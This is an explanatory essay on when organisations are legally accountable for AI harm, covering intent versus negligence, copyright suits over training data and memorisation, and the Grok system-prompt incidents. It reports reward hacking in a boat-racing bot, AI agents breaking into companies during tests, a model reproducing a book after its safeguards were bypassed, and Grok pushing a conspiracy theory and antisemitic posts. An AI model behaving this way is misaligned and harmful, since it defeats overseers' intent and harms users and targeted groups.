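# Induced Behaviour and Negligence as Grounds for Holding Organisations Accountable for Harm Done by AI Systems

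## What the two grounds are, and how organisations shape AI behaviour

Accountability for AI harm concerns who must answer when an AI system injures people, misleads them or takes what belongs to them. The system cannot pay damages or go to prison, so courts and regulators look to the organisations behind it. The developer trains the model and the deployer uses it in a product or service, though one company often does both.

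An organisation can be at fault for harm done by its AI system on two grounds. It may have induced the system's behaviour, which means it deliberately brought that behaviour about through its choice of data, rewards, instructions or tools. Or it may have been negligent, which means it failed to take the care a reasonable organisation would have taken, and someone to whom it owed that care came to harm. Negligence in AI usually involves a known case, a situation where the organisation knows, or should know, that its system fails.

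Suppose a developer copies a library of novels without a licence and trains a model on them. The developer chose the books and intended the copying that the novelists complain of. Now suppose a company builds a driverless car and never trains it on sudden braking by the vehicle in front. The company didn't want a crash, but drivers brake suddenly every day, and any motorist could have warned the company about it.

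Here, "deliberately" means that the organisation intended the behaviour, not necessarily the harm. The developer with the novels may sincerely believe that its copying is lawful and hurts nobody, but it has still induced the behaviour. Whether doing so was wrong is a separate question.

### What is chosen and what emerges

Blame was easier to trace in older software. Stanford HAI explains that earlier artificial agents were essentially large collections of "if/then" statements, and when one misbehaved, an engineer could hope to find the lines responsible. Current models learn patterns from data, and nobody writes out their behaviour. Organisations shape it indirectly, at several points between the first design decision and the last software update. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sorts these points into layers and argues that human intent is present in every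 layer.

Someone has to choose the objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to raise or lower, before any learning can start. Training then determines how the model meets it. Hilbert's example is an American healthcare algorithm, typical of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers wanted to find patients who needed extra care, but they had it predict past healthcare costs, which are easier to measure than need. Because they chose this proxy, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help, although nobody chose that result.

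An organisation chooses what to include in and exclude from its training data, and the model learns patterns that no one listed in advance. Engineers often cannot trace a decision back to a particular moment in training, which *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) identifies as an obstacle to proving negligence. Gaps in the data can do as much harm as its contents. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a medical diagnosis system trained mostly on data from one demographic group. The paper classes this as negligence because the company, although it did not knowingly release a bad model, never built the means to discover that the model was bad.

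Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and often by using a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour they never thought of. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a bot for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because looping through targets along the way earned more points.

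Scaffolding is everything built around the finished model that steers what it does: tools, memory, surrounding software, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. The organisation's choices are easiest to read here because many of them are in plain English. Organisations also choose what to leave out. Hilbert describes a chatbot whose designer cut the memory between turns, so it can't connect a message about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and nearby gun shops. He holds the designer of the chat product more responsible for that than the developer of the underlying model.

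After release, the organisation monitors the system and decides which logs to keep, who reads the complaints and how fast a fix goes out. This is also when it receives most of its notice, the legal term for information that makes a failure known to it. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) works through an accident in which a robot hits a baby's stroller that blended into an advertising banner behind it. One possible cause the paper lists is that a supplier knew of a safety flaw in the robot's vision software and was slow to send out the update.

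Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a fair die sets the odds but doesn't choose the result of any roll. The comparison is useful because it rules out two simple answers, that the company chose every output and that it chose none. It doesn't settle the question of fault, because someone made a decision at every point above and many of those decisions were reasonable.

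### The ladder of fault

The distinction between inducing a harm and neglecting to prevent it comes from more than one author. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of criminal liability. In the first, a person commits a crime through an AI system, much as a dog's owner might order the dog to attack. The second covers harm that was a natural and probable consequence of what a programmer or user did. Under the third, the AI system itself would be criminally liable.

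Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, reject the third because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and develop the other two into something close to the distinction between induced behaviour and negligence. If a person intends the system to cause the harm, or knows that it will, the law can treat the system as that person's innocent instrument. Otherwise, a prosecutor can rely on recklessness or negligence, provided the risk was foreseeable. Abbott and Sarch are concerned with crimes and individual people, but extending the idea to civil claims against companies is a short step because criminal and civil law grade fault in a similar way. The two grounds are best understood as applying that grading to AI.

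The standard American levels of fault are set out in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that many states have adapted. They are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability sits below them. It makes someone liable for harm they caused, without proof of intent or carelessness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) warns that other countries draw the lines a little differently.

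In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A parent asks about a feverish child, the chatbot gives the adult dose, and the child ends up in hospital. The chain's fault depends on what happened before that conversation.

- Purpose: the system prompt tells the chatbot to recommend adult doses for children, because bigger doses sell more medicine. A person acts purposely when the result is their "conscious object", and the adult dose was exactly that.
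- Knowledge: to keep conversations short, the chain removes the question about the patient's age. Its logs show parents asking about children every day. It doesn't want any child to get an adult dose, but it is aware that this is practically certain to happen.
- Recklessness: tests before launch show that the chatbot sometimes ignores an age the parent has typed in. Managers read the results and launch anyway, aware of a serious and unjustified risk.
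- Negligence: the chain never tests children's doses. A reasonable pharmacy would have.
- Strict liability: the chain tests children's doses thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, and the error turns up regardless. The chain is not at fault, and it pays only if the law makes it answer for the harm anyway.

The chain in the first version might object that it wanted sales, not overdoses. That defence fails because the law treats the means a person uses as intended, as well as the end. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

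Induced behaviour corresponds to purpose and knowledge, while the second ground can involve either recklessness or negligence. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a driver who knows the brakes are shoddy is reckless, and one who never had them checked is negligent. An organisation that holds a crash report and does nothing is therefore in a worse position than one that never looked, even though people would ordinarily call both negligent. This may give companies a reason not to look, which the law partly addresses by treating an organisation as knowing what it should have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this principle to driverless cars and argues that the data a car records about a collision should count as its developer's knowledge.

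### What a negligence claim has to show

Most civil claims over carelessness involving AI depend on four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines these elements for the people who build models, and they also apply to the pharmacy.

The duty of care is rarely in dispute. Modern courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, and a pharmacy plainly owes care to people who ask it about medicine. A developer that gives its model away has more room to argue that it owes no duty, at least to distant victims it could not have foreseen.

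Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have removed. Following industry practice helps a defendant but doesn't excuse it if the whole industry is careless, and defendants don't have to adopt the very latest research. Choi doubts that AI developers agree enough on good practice for this standard to work well. He suggests judging them by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that English law has a version of this rule, from the *Bolam* case, which protects professionals who follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, so long as the practice survives logical scrutiny. Judging developers this way would be lenient, because they would largely set the standard themselves.

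To prove causation, a claimant must show that the child would not have been hurt but for the pharmacy's failure, and that the injury was not too remote or too surprising. The second requirement depends on whether a reasonable organisation would have foreseen that kind of harm, and it is the most contested part of AI cases. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that claimants will struggle here, because AI agents may act in ways that are hard to predict. Choi gives that defence less weight, arguing that only the general nature of the injury needs to be foreseeable, not the exact manner, and that a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for doing so. Choi's argument is stronger. No one could have predicted the pharmacy chatbot's exact sentence, but a wrong dose was an obvious risk.

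The last element is actual harm, typically to a person's body or property. Courts often turn away claims for purely financial loss.

Some harms fit neither ground. Abbott and Sarch imagine a shopping program that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects that radioactive material is useful, and orders some to student housing, where it kills students. In their example, the programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Abbott and Sarch think such cases will be rare.

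### Why the ground makes a practical difference

The two grounds require different evidence. To show that a company induced a behaviour, a claimant needs evidence of a decision, such as an instruction in a system prompt, a list of data sources or an email. A company has no mind, so courts look at what its people knew and wanted. Negligence requires no proof of a state of mind, but the claimant must show what the company should have done differently. Hilbert points out that this can require expert auditors and access to the company's own systems when the model is opaque. In a civil suit on either ground, the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

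Damages can also grow with the degree of fault. Compensation covers the loss, whatever the defendant was thinking. Punitive damages are additional and are rarely awarded for simple carelessness. California requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about the design of Instagram and YouTube, the jury found such proof against Meta and Google and awarded punitive damages, Hilbert reports. Malice in California includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a company that knew of a danger and carried on can owe punitive damages even if it didn't want anyone hurt. In United States copyright law, the ceiling on statutory damages rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful.

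A Just Security guide for lawyers explains that criminal punishment is mostly for deliberate conduct. The exceptions tend to involve deaths. Abbott and Sarch mention BP, which agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an accident they attribute to negligence with drilling machinery.

California's insurance code frees an insurer from paying for a loss that the insured caused wilfully, but keeps it liable for losses from negligence. A victim who proves intent may therefore face a defendant with no insurance cover for the loss, so lawyers sometimes plead negligence even where they suspect intent.

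### Liability, blame and regulatory accountability

Everything so far has been about legal liability, where a court orders a defendant to compensate someone or convicts it of a crime. Moral blame is a judgement that anyone can make, and either can apply without the other. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy did not allow, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Clatterbuck and colleagues suspect that a disclaimer would probably have protected the airline from liability. But the chatbot would still have given a grieving customer false information, and people could still have blamed the airline for that.

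Regulatory accountability is a duty to satisfy a public authority, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, who may get a ticket but has committed no negligence in the civil sense. The European Union's AI Act works like the ticket. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told InfoQ (2026) that it obliges those who build systems that could alter people's lives to show that they followed best practice. Records make this kind of accountability possible, and according to a United Nations University post, they are the reason investigators have explained deaths involving driverless cars so quickly. The two grounds also appear in the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models that breaks the Act "intentionally or negligently" up to 3% of worldwide annual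 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Disputes over AI harm can concern legal liability, blame or regulatory accountability, and some concern more than one. The suits over unlicensed books and songs, and over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, concern legal liability. The instructions given to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, chiefly raise questions of blame and regulatory accountability, as do the AI agents that broke into outside companies during tests. Crashes of driverless cars lead to liability claims, and the failures that Waymo and Tesla already knew of are also a matter for safety regulators. State and federal AI laws set duties that courts or regulators can enforce, while proposals for strict liability would change only who pays. Experiments that trace bad behaviour to training data don't settle questions of liability, blame or regulatory accountability, but they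 are relevant to what a developer should have foreseen.

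## Training on books and songs without a licence

Copyright suits are the usual example of an AI developer deliberately causing harm through its choice of data, since developers choose to train on books and songs. These suits involve two separate wrongs that people often treat as one. First, the developer itself copies books or songs to train a model. Later, the trained model may reproduce some of them for a user, which is behaviour of the AI system that the developer may have tried hard to prevent.

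### How Anthropic got its books

*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of such unlicensed copying. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2021, just after the company's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

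Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations drop. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

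Engineers picked sets of books from this library and tested different mixtures on different models. They wanted well-written books because customers wanted Claude to write well. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have done without books, for example by paying staff writers to write good prose, but that would have cost more. A claimant could hardly hope for better evidence of deliberate choice, because the emails show what people at the company wanted, what they knew about the source of the files, and which alternatives they passed over.

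### Training was fair use, and the pirate library wasn't

American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, which gives the work a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.

Alsup held that copying books to train a model was fair use. He called the purpose "spectacularly" transformative and compared the model to a reader who learns from good books and then writes something new. The only factor that counted against Anthropic was that the books were creative and expressive. The plaintiffs argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books.

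Alsup also allowed the scanning of purchased books, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. The pirated library failed on all four factors. Anthropic said it had needed the files for training, but it had kept books it had decided never to train on, so he treated the library as a separate use. He doubted that any company could justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it trained on them at once and then deleted them, but he didn't need to decide that. He also said that buying a copy later would not cancel the liability for stealing one earlier.

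Anthropic's state of mind played almost no part in Judge Alsup's ruling. Copyright infringement in the United States requires no intent, so a company that copies a protected book infringes even if it honestly believes it has permission. Fair use is also largely objective, so Alsup looked at what Anthropic did with the copies and used the emails only as evidence of that. Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith. Bad faith would have mattered if a jury had gone on to set damages.

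### What the settlement paid for

American copyright owners who registered their works in time can ask for statutory damages, a sum per work within limits set by Congress, instead of proving their losses. The limits depend on fault. Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. It is innocent if the infringer didn't know and had no reason to. The table applies each range to the 482,460 works that the Bartz settlement covers.

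| Finding | Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement | as little as $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $362 million to $14.5 billion |
| Wilful infringement | up to $150,000 | $72.4 billion |
| The settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |

Anthropic was facing trial, and the court had already found that its co-founder knew the books were pirated. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the company's theoretical exposure above $70 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same court gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

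The usual figure of $3,000 per work is rounded. Dividing the full $1.5 billion by the 482,460 works gives about $3,109. Lawyers' fees and other costs take up to $122 million, which leaves roughly $2,855 per work before interest. Claimants may get somewhat more, because the parties expect to share out any unclaimed money, and owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November.

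Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the settlement covers far fewer works because the downloads contained duplicates and the class includes only books from LibGen and PiLiMi that have a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. Owners of books outside the class keep their claims.

Alsup had already held that training was fair use, and only Anthropic's pirated library was going to trial when the company settled. The common description of the settlement as payment for using pirated copies to train Claude, which Fortune (2026) repeated, misses this distinction. Anthropic represented that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on portions of both, which is compatible with that statement if those models were never released commercially. The settlement requires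 Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude's outputs reproduce.

### The fight over market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case about training its Llama models on books by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks these cases, he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had no meaningful evidence of it.

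Chhabria still expected that training without permission would often be illegal, and said these authors had made the wrong arguments. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a person who learns to write can't produce competing books nearly as fast as a model. His position is stronger than Alsup's. Copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such, as Alsup pointed out, but the fourth factor concerns the effect on the market for a work. The volume of competing text is clearly relevant to that, although its effect still has to be proved.

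Developers also object to licensing on practical grounds. Training takes billions of words, and Anthropic told Alsup that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than it stood to gain. Rights holders reply that licences are available, and Alsup noted in his ruling that another large technology company soon reached a deal with a major publisher. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop but held that authors had no right to it. The argument over lost licence fees tends to be circular, because whether owners were entitled to those fees depends on whether training is fair use. Evidence of licensing deals can't settle that question by itself.

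In September 2026 the rights holders won on appeal in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The lower court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for much the same purpose.

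ROSS's product returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed users a headnote. So a company can be liable for copying at the training stage even when everything its system produces is lawful. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters also argued that ROSS had acted in bad faith by getting the content through a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence.

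Commentators dispute how far the ruling extends to chatbots. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rights holders' view that much of it applies to chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for giving headnotes copyright when there may be few ways to state a point of law. ROSS's AI was not generative, and a general chatbot is not a direct substitute for any one book, so a developer like Anthropic has real grounds to distinguish its own case. News publishers are in a stronger position than novelists because a chatbot that summarises today's news competes quite directly with a newspaper. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the New York Times and others opposed the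 two companies' attempt to win on fair use without a trial.

For now, whether unlicensed training is lawful in the United States depends heavily on the facts of each case. The Copyright Office similarly said in May 2025 that some training uses may be fair and others not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

### How a model comes to memorise text

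Copies of books and songs go into training, and the trained model can then reproduce them because of how training works. A developer first converts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model repeatedly tries to predict the next token, and after each attempt, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely.

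Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, common facts and styles of writing. But if the same passage turns up many times, the small adjustments add up until the model assigns a high probability to each successive token of the exact text. The words of a song then exist only as tendencies spread over billions of parameters, not as a file, but a user who types the opening line may still get the rest. Lyrics are especially likely to be memorised because they are short, repetitive and copied on so many websites.

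*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that even the largest models tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost completely, including *1984* and a Harry Potter novel.

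Memorisation can happen without anyone at Meta intending it, because it is a side effect of the data and training objective that developers choose. But the side effect is well known, and developers can reduce it, for example by removing duplicates before training. Alsup quotes an Anthropic document recording that its models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". A developer that knows this about its models can't claim the risk was unforeseeable.

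Filters are the other main precaution. Anthropic placed software between the user and the model to screen both requests and answers, and the plaintiffs in Bartz did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Alsup relied on this repeatedly, and said that infringing outputs would make it a different case. But *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of a Harry Potter novel after its safeguards were bypassed. Few people would do this to avoid buying the book, so the result is weaker evidence of lost sales than it is against the claim that filters stop all copying.

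### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model has memorised a song, the developer may be holding an unlicensed copy of it before anyone uses the model. Courts in three countries have considered this question, and their answers are hard to reconcile.

In Bartz, Alsup assumed that the models contained compressed copies of the books. He still found for Anthropic, because he treated any copies that training reasonably required as part of the same transformative use.

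The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced them in response to simple prompts, with web search switched off. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court rejected both arguments. It held that memorised lyrics in the parameters are a reproduction, even though they exist only as probabilities, and that displaying them in a chat is a further reproduction. German law has an exception for text and data mining, which can cover the copying needed to assemble and analyse training data. The court held that the exception does not cover keeping the works in the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

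Fault matters more under German copyright law than under American law. A German court can order an infringer to stop without finding fault, but it can award damages only if the infringer acted intentionally or negligently. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for damages, so the case is one of the few in which memorisation has led to fault-based liability.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, complained that Stability had used its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy". The judge,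 Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model does not store the photographs.

The German and British decisions partly reflect different facts. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular lyrics, whereas the British judge found that the model before her contained no copies. The Munich approach is more convincing where memorisation is proven, because if a system can reliably produce a song's words on request, it makes little practical difference that they are not in a file.

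Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark on generated pictures. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, stresses that a model provider can't shift this liability to its users. The watermarks illustrate unintended behaviour. Stability had no use for a rival's logo on its pictures, but the model learned to draw it because it appeared on so many training photographs.

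### Who causes the output

According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, asked an American court in March 2026 to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic argues that the training was fair use and that users cause any outputs containing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

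American courts generally hold a defendant directly liable only if the defendant itself caused the copying. When a customer uses the photocopier in a copy shop, the customer makes the copy. If Claude is like the photocopier, Anthropic could be liable for outputs only on the basis of its users' infringement, and that kind of liability is now much harder to establish.

The main rule comes from the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *MGM v. Grokster*. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that people used mostly to swap pirated music and films. The Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". There was strong evidence that both companies had this intent. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and they earned more from advertising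 the more people used the software. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, though the Court added that a missing filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

Inducement in copyright law means encouraging other people to infringe, as Grokster did with people who copied songs, whereas inducing behaviour in an AI system means shaping what the system does. A developer could do both by advertising a chatbot as a free source of lyrics and training it to recite them.

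In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally, and Cox had disconnected very few of those subscribers. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for that purpose, not merely if it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Claimants can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or designed the service for it.

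Under *Cox*, a developer would not be liable for its users' copying merely because it knew they were extracting lyrics and did nothing. This removes an argument against AI companies that would otherwise look promising. A claimant could still try vicarious liability, which in copyright depends on control over the infringer and a direct financial benefit.

The publishers therefore need to establish that Anthropic itself makes the copies. The photocopier comparison is weaker than it looks, because a photocopier needs the user to supply the page, while Claude supplies the words of a song when the user gives only its title. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible in much the same situation. Anthropic's argument is stronger when a user pastes in half a song and asks for the rest, or deliberately tries to bypass the filters.

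Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing the publishers' case, has sounded undecided. In October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics generated by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, named Amodei personally as well as the company. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed it with permission to amend.

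### How well the example fits induced behaviour

Anthropic downloaded the books deliberately, but this wasn't the behaviour of an AI system. If the company had pirated seven million books for its staff to read, the authors would have had essentially the same claim. We can therefore learn little from the largest payment so far in this area about responsibility for what AI systems do.

Anthropic trained Claude on well-written books because it wanted Claude to write well, and Claude does. This is induced behaviour in the full sense, but Anthropic won this part of the case. *Ross* shows that other developers may lose on training, but there too the wrong was in the copying, and the search engine's behaviour was unobjectionable.

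An AI system that reproduces a song or a chapter is itself doing something harmful, but it is difficult to show that the developer intended this. Developers generally don't want their models to recite training data, and they build filters to stop it. Choosing the data doesn't mean choosing all of its consequences, so memorisation usually belongs with the known failures, where the relevant evidence is what the developer knew about duplicates in the data and how well it tested its filters. A company would be much closer to inducing the behaviour if it released a product that it was practically certain would reproduce lyrics, or if it trained its model to answer requests for lyrics with the full text.

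Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a product looks up articles and reproduces them in its answers, is a better example of deliberate inducement than memorisation is. The news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft includes a claim about this technique. The developer builds the software that fetches an article and passes it to the model, so it can hardly call the use of that article a side effect of training. The use may still be lawful, depending on fair use and any licence.

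## Instructions given to Grok

It is hard to show that a developer wanted its chatbot to recite song lyrics. System prompts provide better evidence, because they state in writing what somebody wanted the model to do. Grok is the best-documented example. Elon Musk's company xAI trained the model and runs it as an account on the social network X, where users call it by typing "@grok" in a post. xAI has owned X since March 2025, which makes it both developer and deployer.

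### South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what users had asked. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok answering a question about a picture of a dog with a long reply about killings of white farmers. When users complained, Grok apologised and then continued to bring up South Africa.

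xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. The company dated the change to 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It didn't say exactly how long the instruction stood, but it had restored the old prompt by the time its explanation appeared on 16 May.

xAI never published the altered wording. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to mention it even in answer to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this, because language models make things up. The reported wording does fit the replies closely.

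### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited the prompt again, this time openly. PolitiFact reports that xAI now instructed Grok to assume viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) adds that the instructions required such claims to be substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

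xAI apologised but didn't blame the edit it had published. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the statement, lists them. They described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for unapologetically blunt, and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. xAI singled out three lines:

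- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

Matching the tone of a thread full of hateful posts meant adding more hate. xAI switched the account off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, just over 16 hours after the update.

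xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but Musk seemed to disagree. After hours of trying to fix Grok through its prompt, he complained that "too much garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. *No Grok No*, written before xAI's full explanation, argues that the published "politically incorrect" line could not have caused the posts alone, because it would not have had that effect on ChatGPT or Claude. It also mentions reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally, which suggests that something in the public bot's setup triggered the posts. Both explanations can be partly right, since the instructions may have triggered the behaviour while training determined how the model would respond to them.

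### How a prompt changes the output

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without retraining. When a user tags Grok, software combines the system prompt, the thread and the user's question, in that order, into one text. The model then calculates P(y | s, u; θ), the probability of each possible next token y given the system prompt s, the thread and question u, and the model's parameters, or weights, θ. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

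Editing the prompt changes s but not θ, which changes only in training. But s is part of every calculation, and models are usually fine-tuned to follow the instructions in it, so one new sentence can alter replies to millions of users within minutes. An extreme opening to a reply also makes an extreme continuation more likely, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

The New York Times used this separation to test xAI's influence on Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which let them supply the prompts xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination,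 so the prompts didn't override everything it had learned in training.

xAI used a similar method to find its three lines. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), it describes running "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops. Doing the same with training data would mean removing suspect documents and training the model again, which for a large model is slow and very expensive. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made a related point to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?*: correcting even one false belief in a model is time-consuming, whereas an organisation can push it towards a message quickly through the system prompt.

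Inducement through a prompt is therefore easier to trace than inducement through training. An investigator can read the instructions and test them one at a time, and the company can log who changed them and when. But this requires the complete instructions. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" line had never appeared in the published history. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta quoted in Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*, suspected that the May instruction was never in the main prompt, and that a separate program had passed it to Grok within an analysis of each post. A claimant would need the company's internal logs as well as the published prompt.

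Tracing the cause also doesn't prove intent. Someone at xAI wanted Grok to be blunt and willing to offend, and in that sense the company induced the tone. There is no good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the praise embarrassed the company and led it to shut the account down. The May instruction is different because, if the reported wording is right, Grok's replies were exactly what the person who wrote it had asked for.

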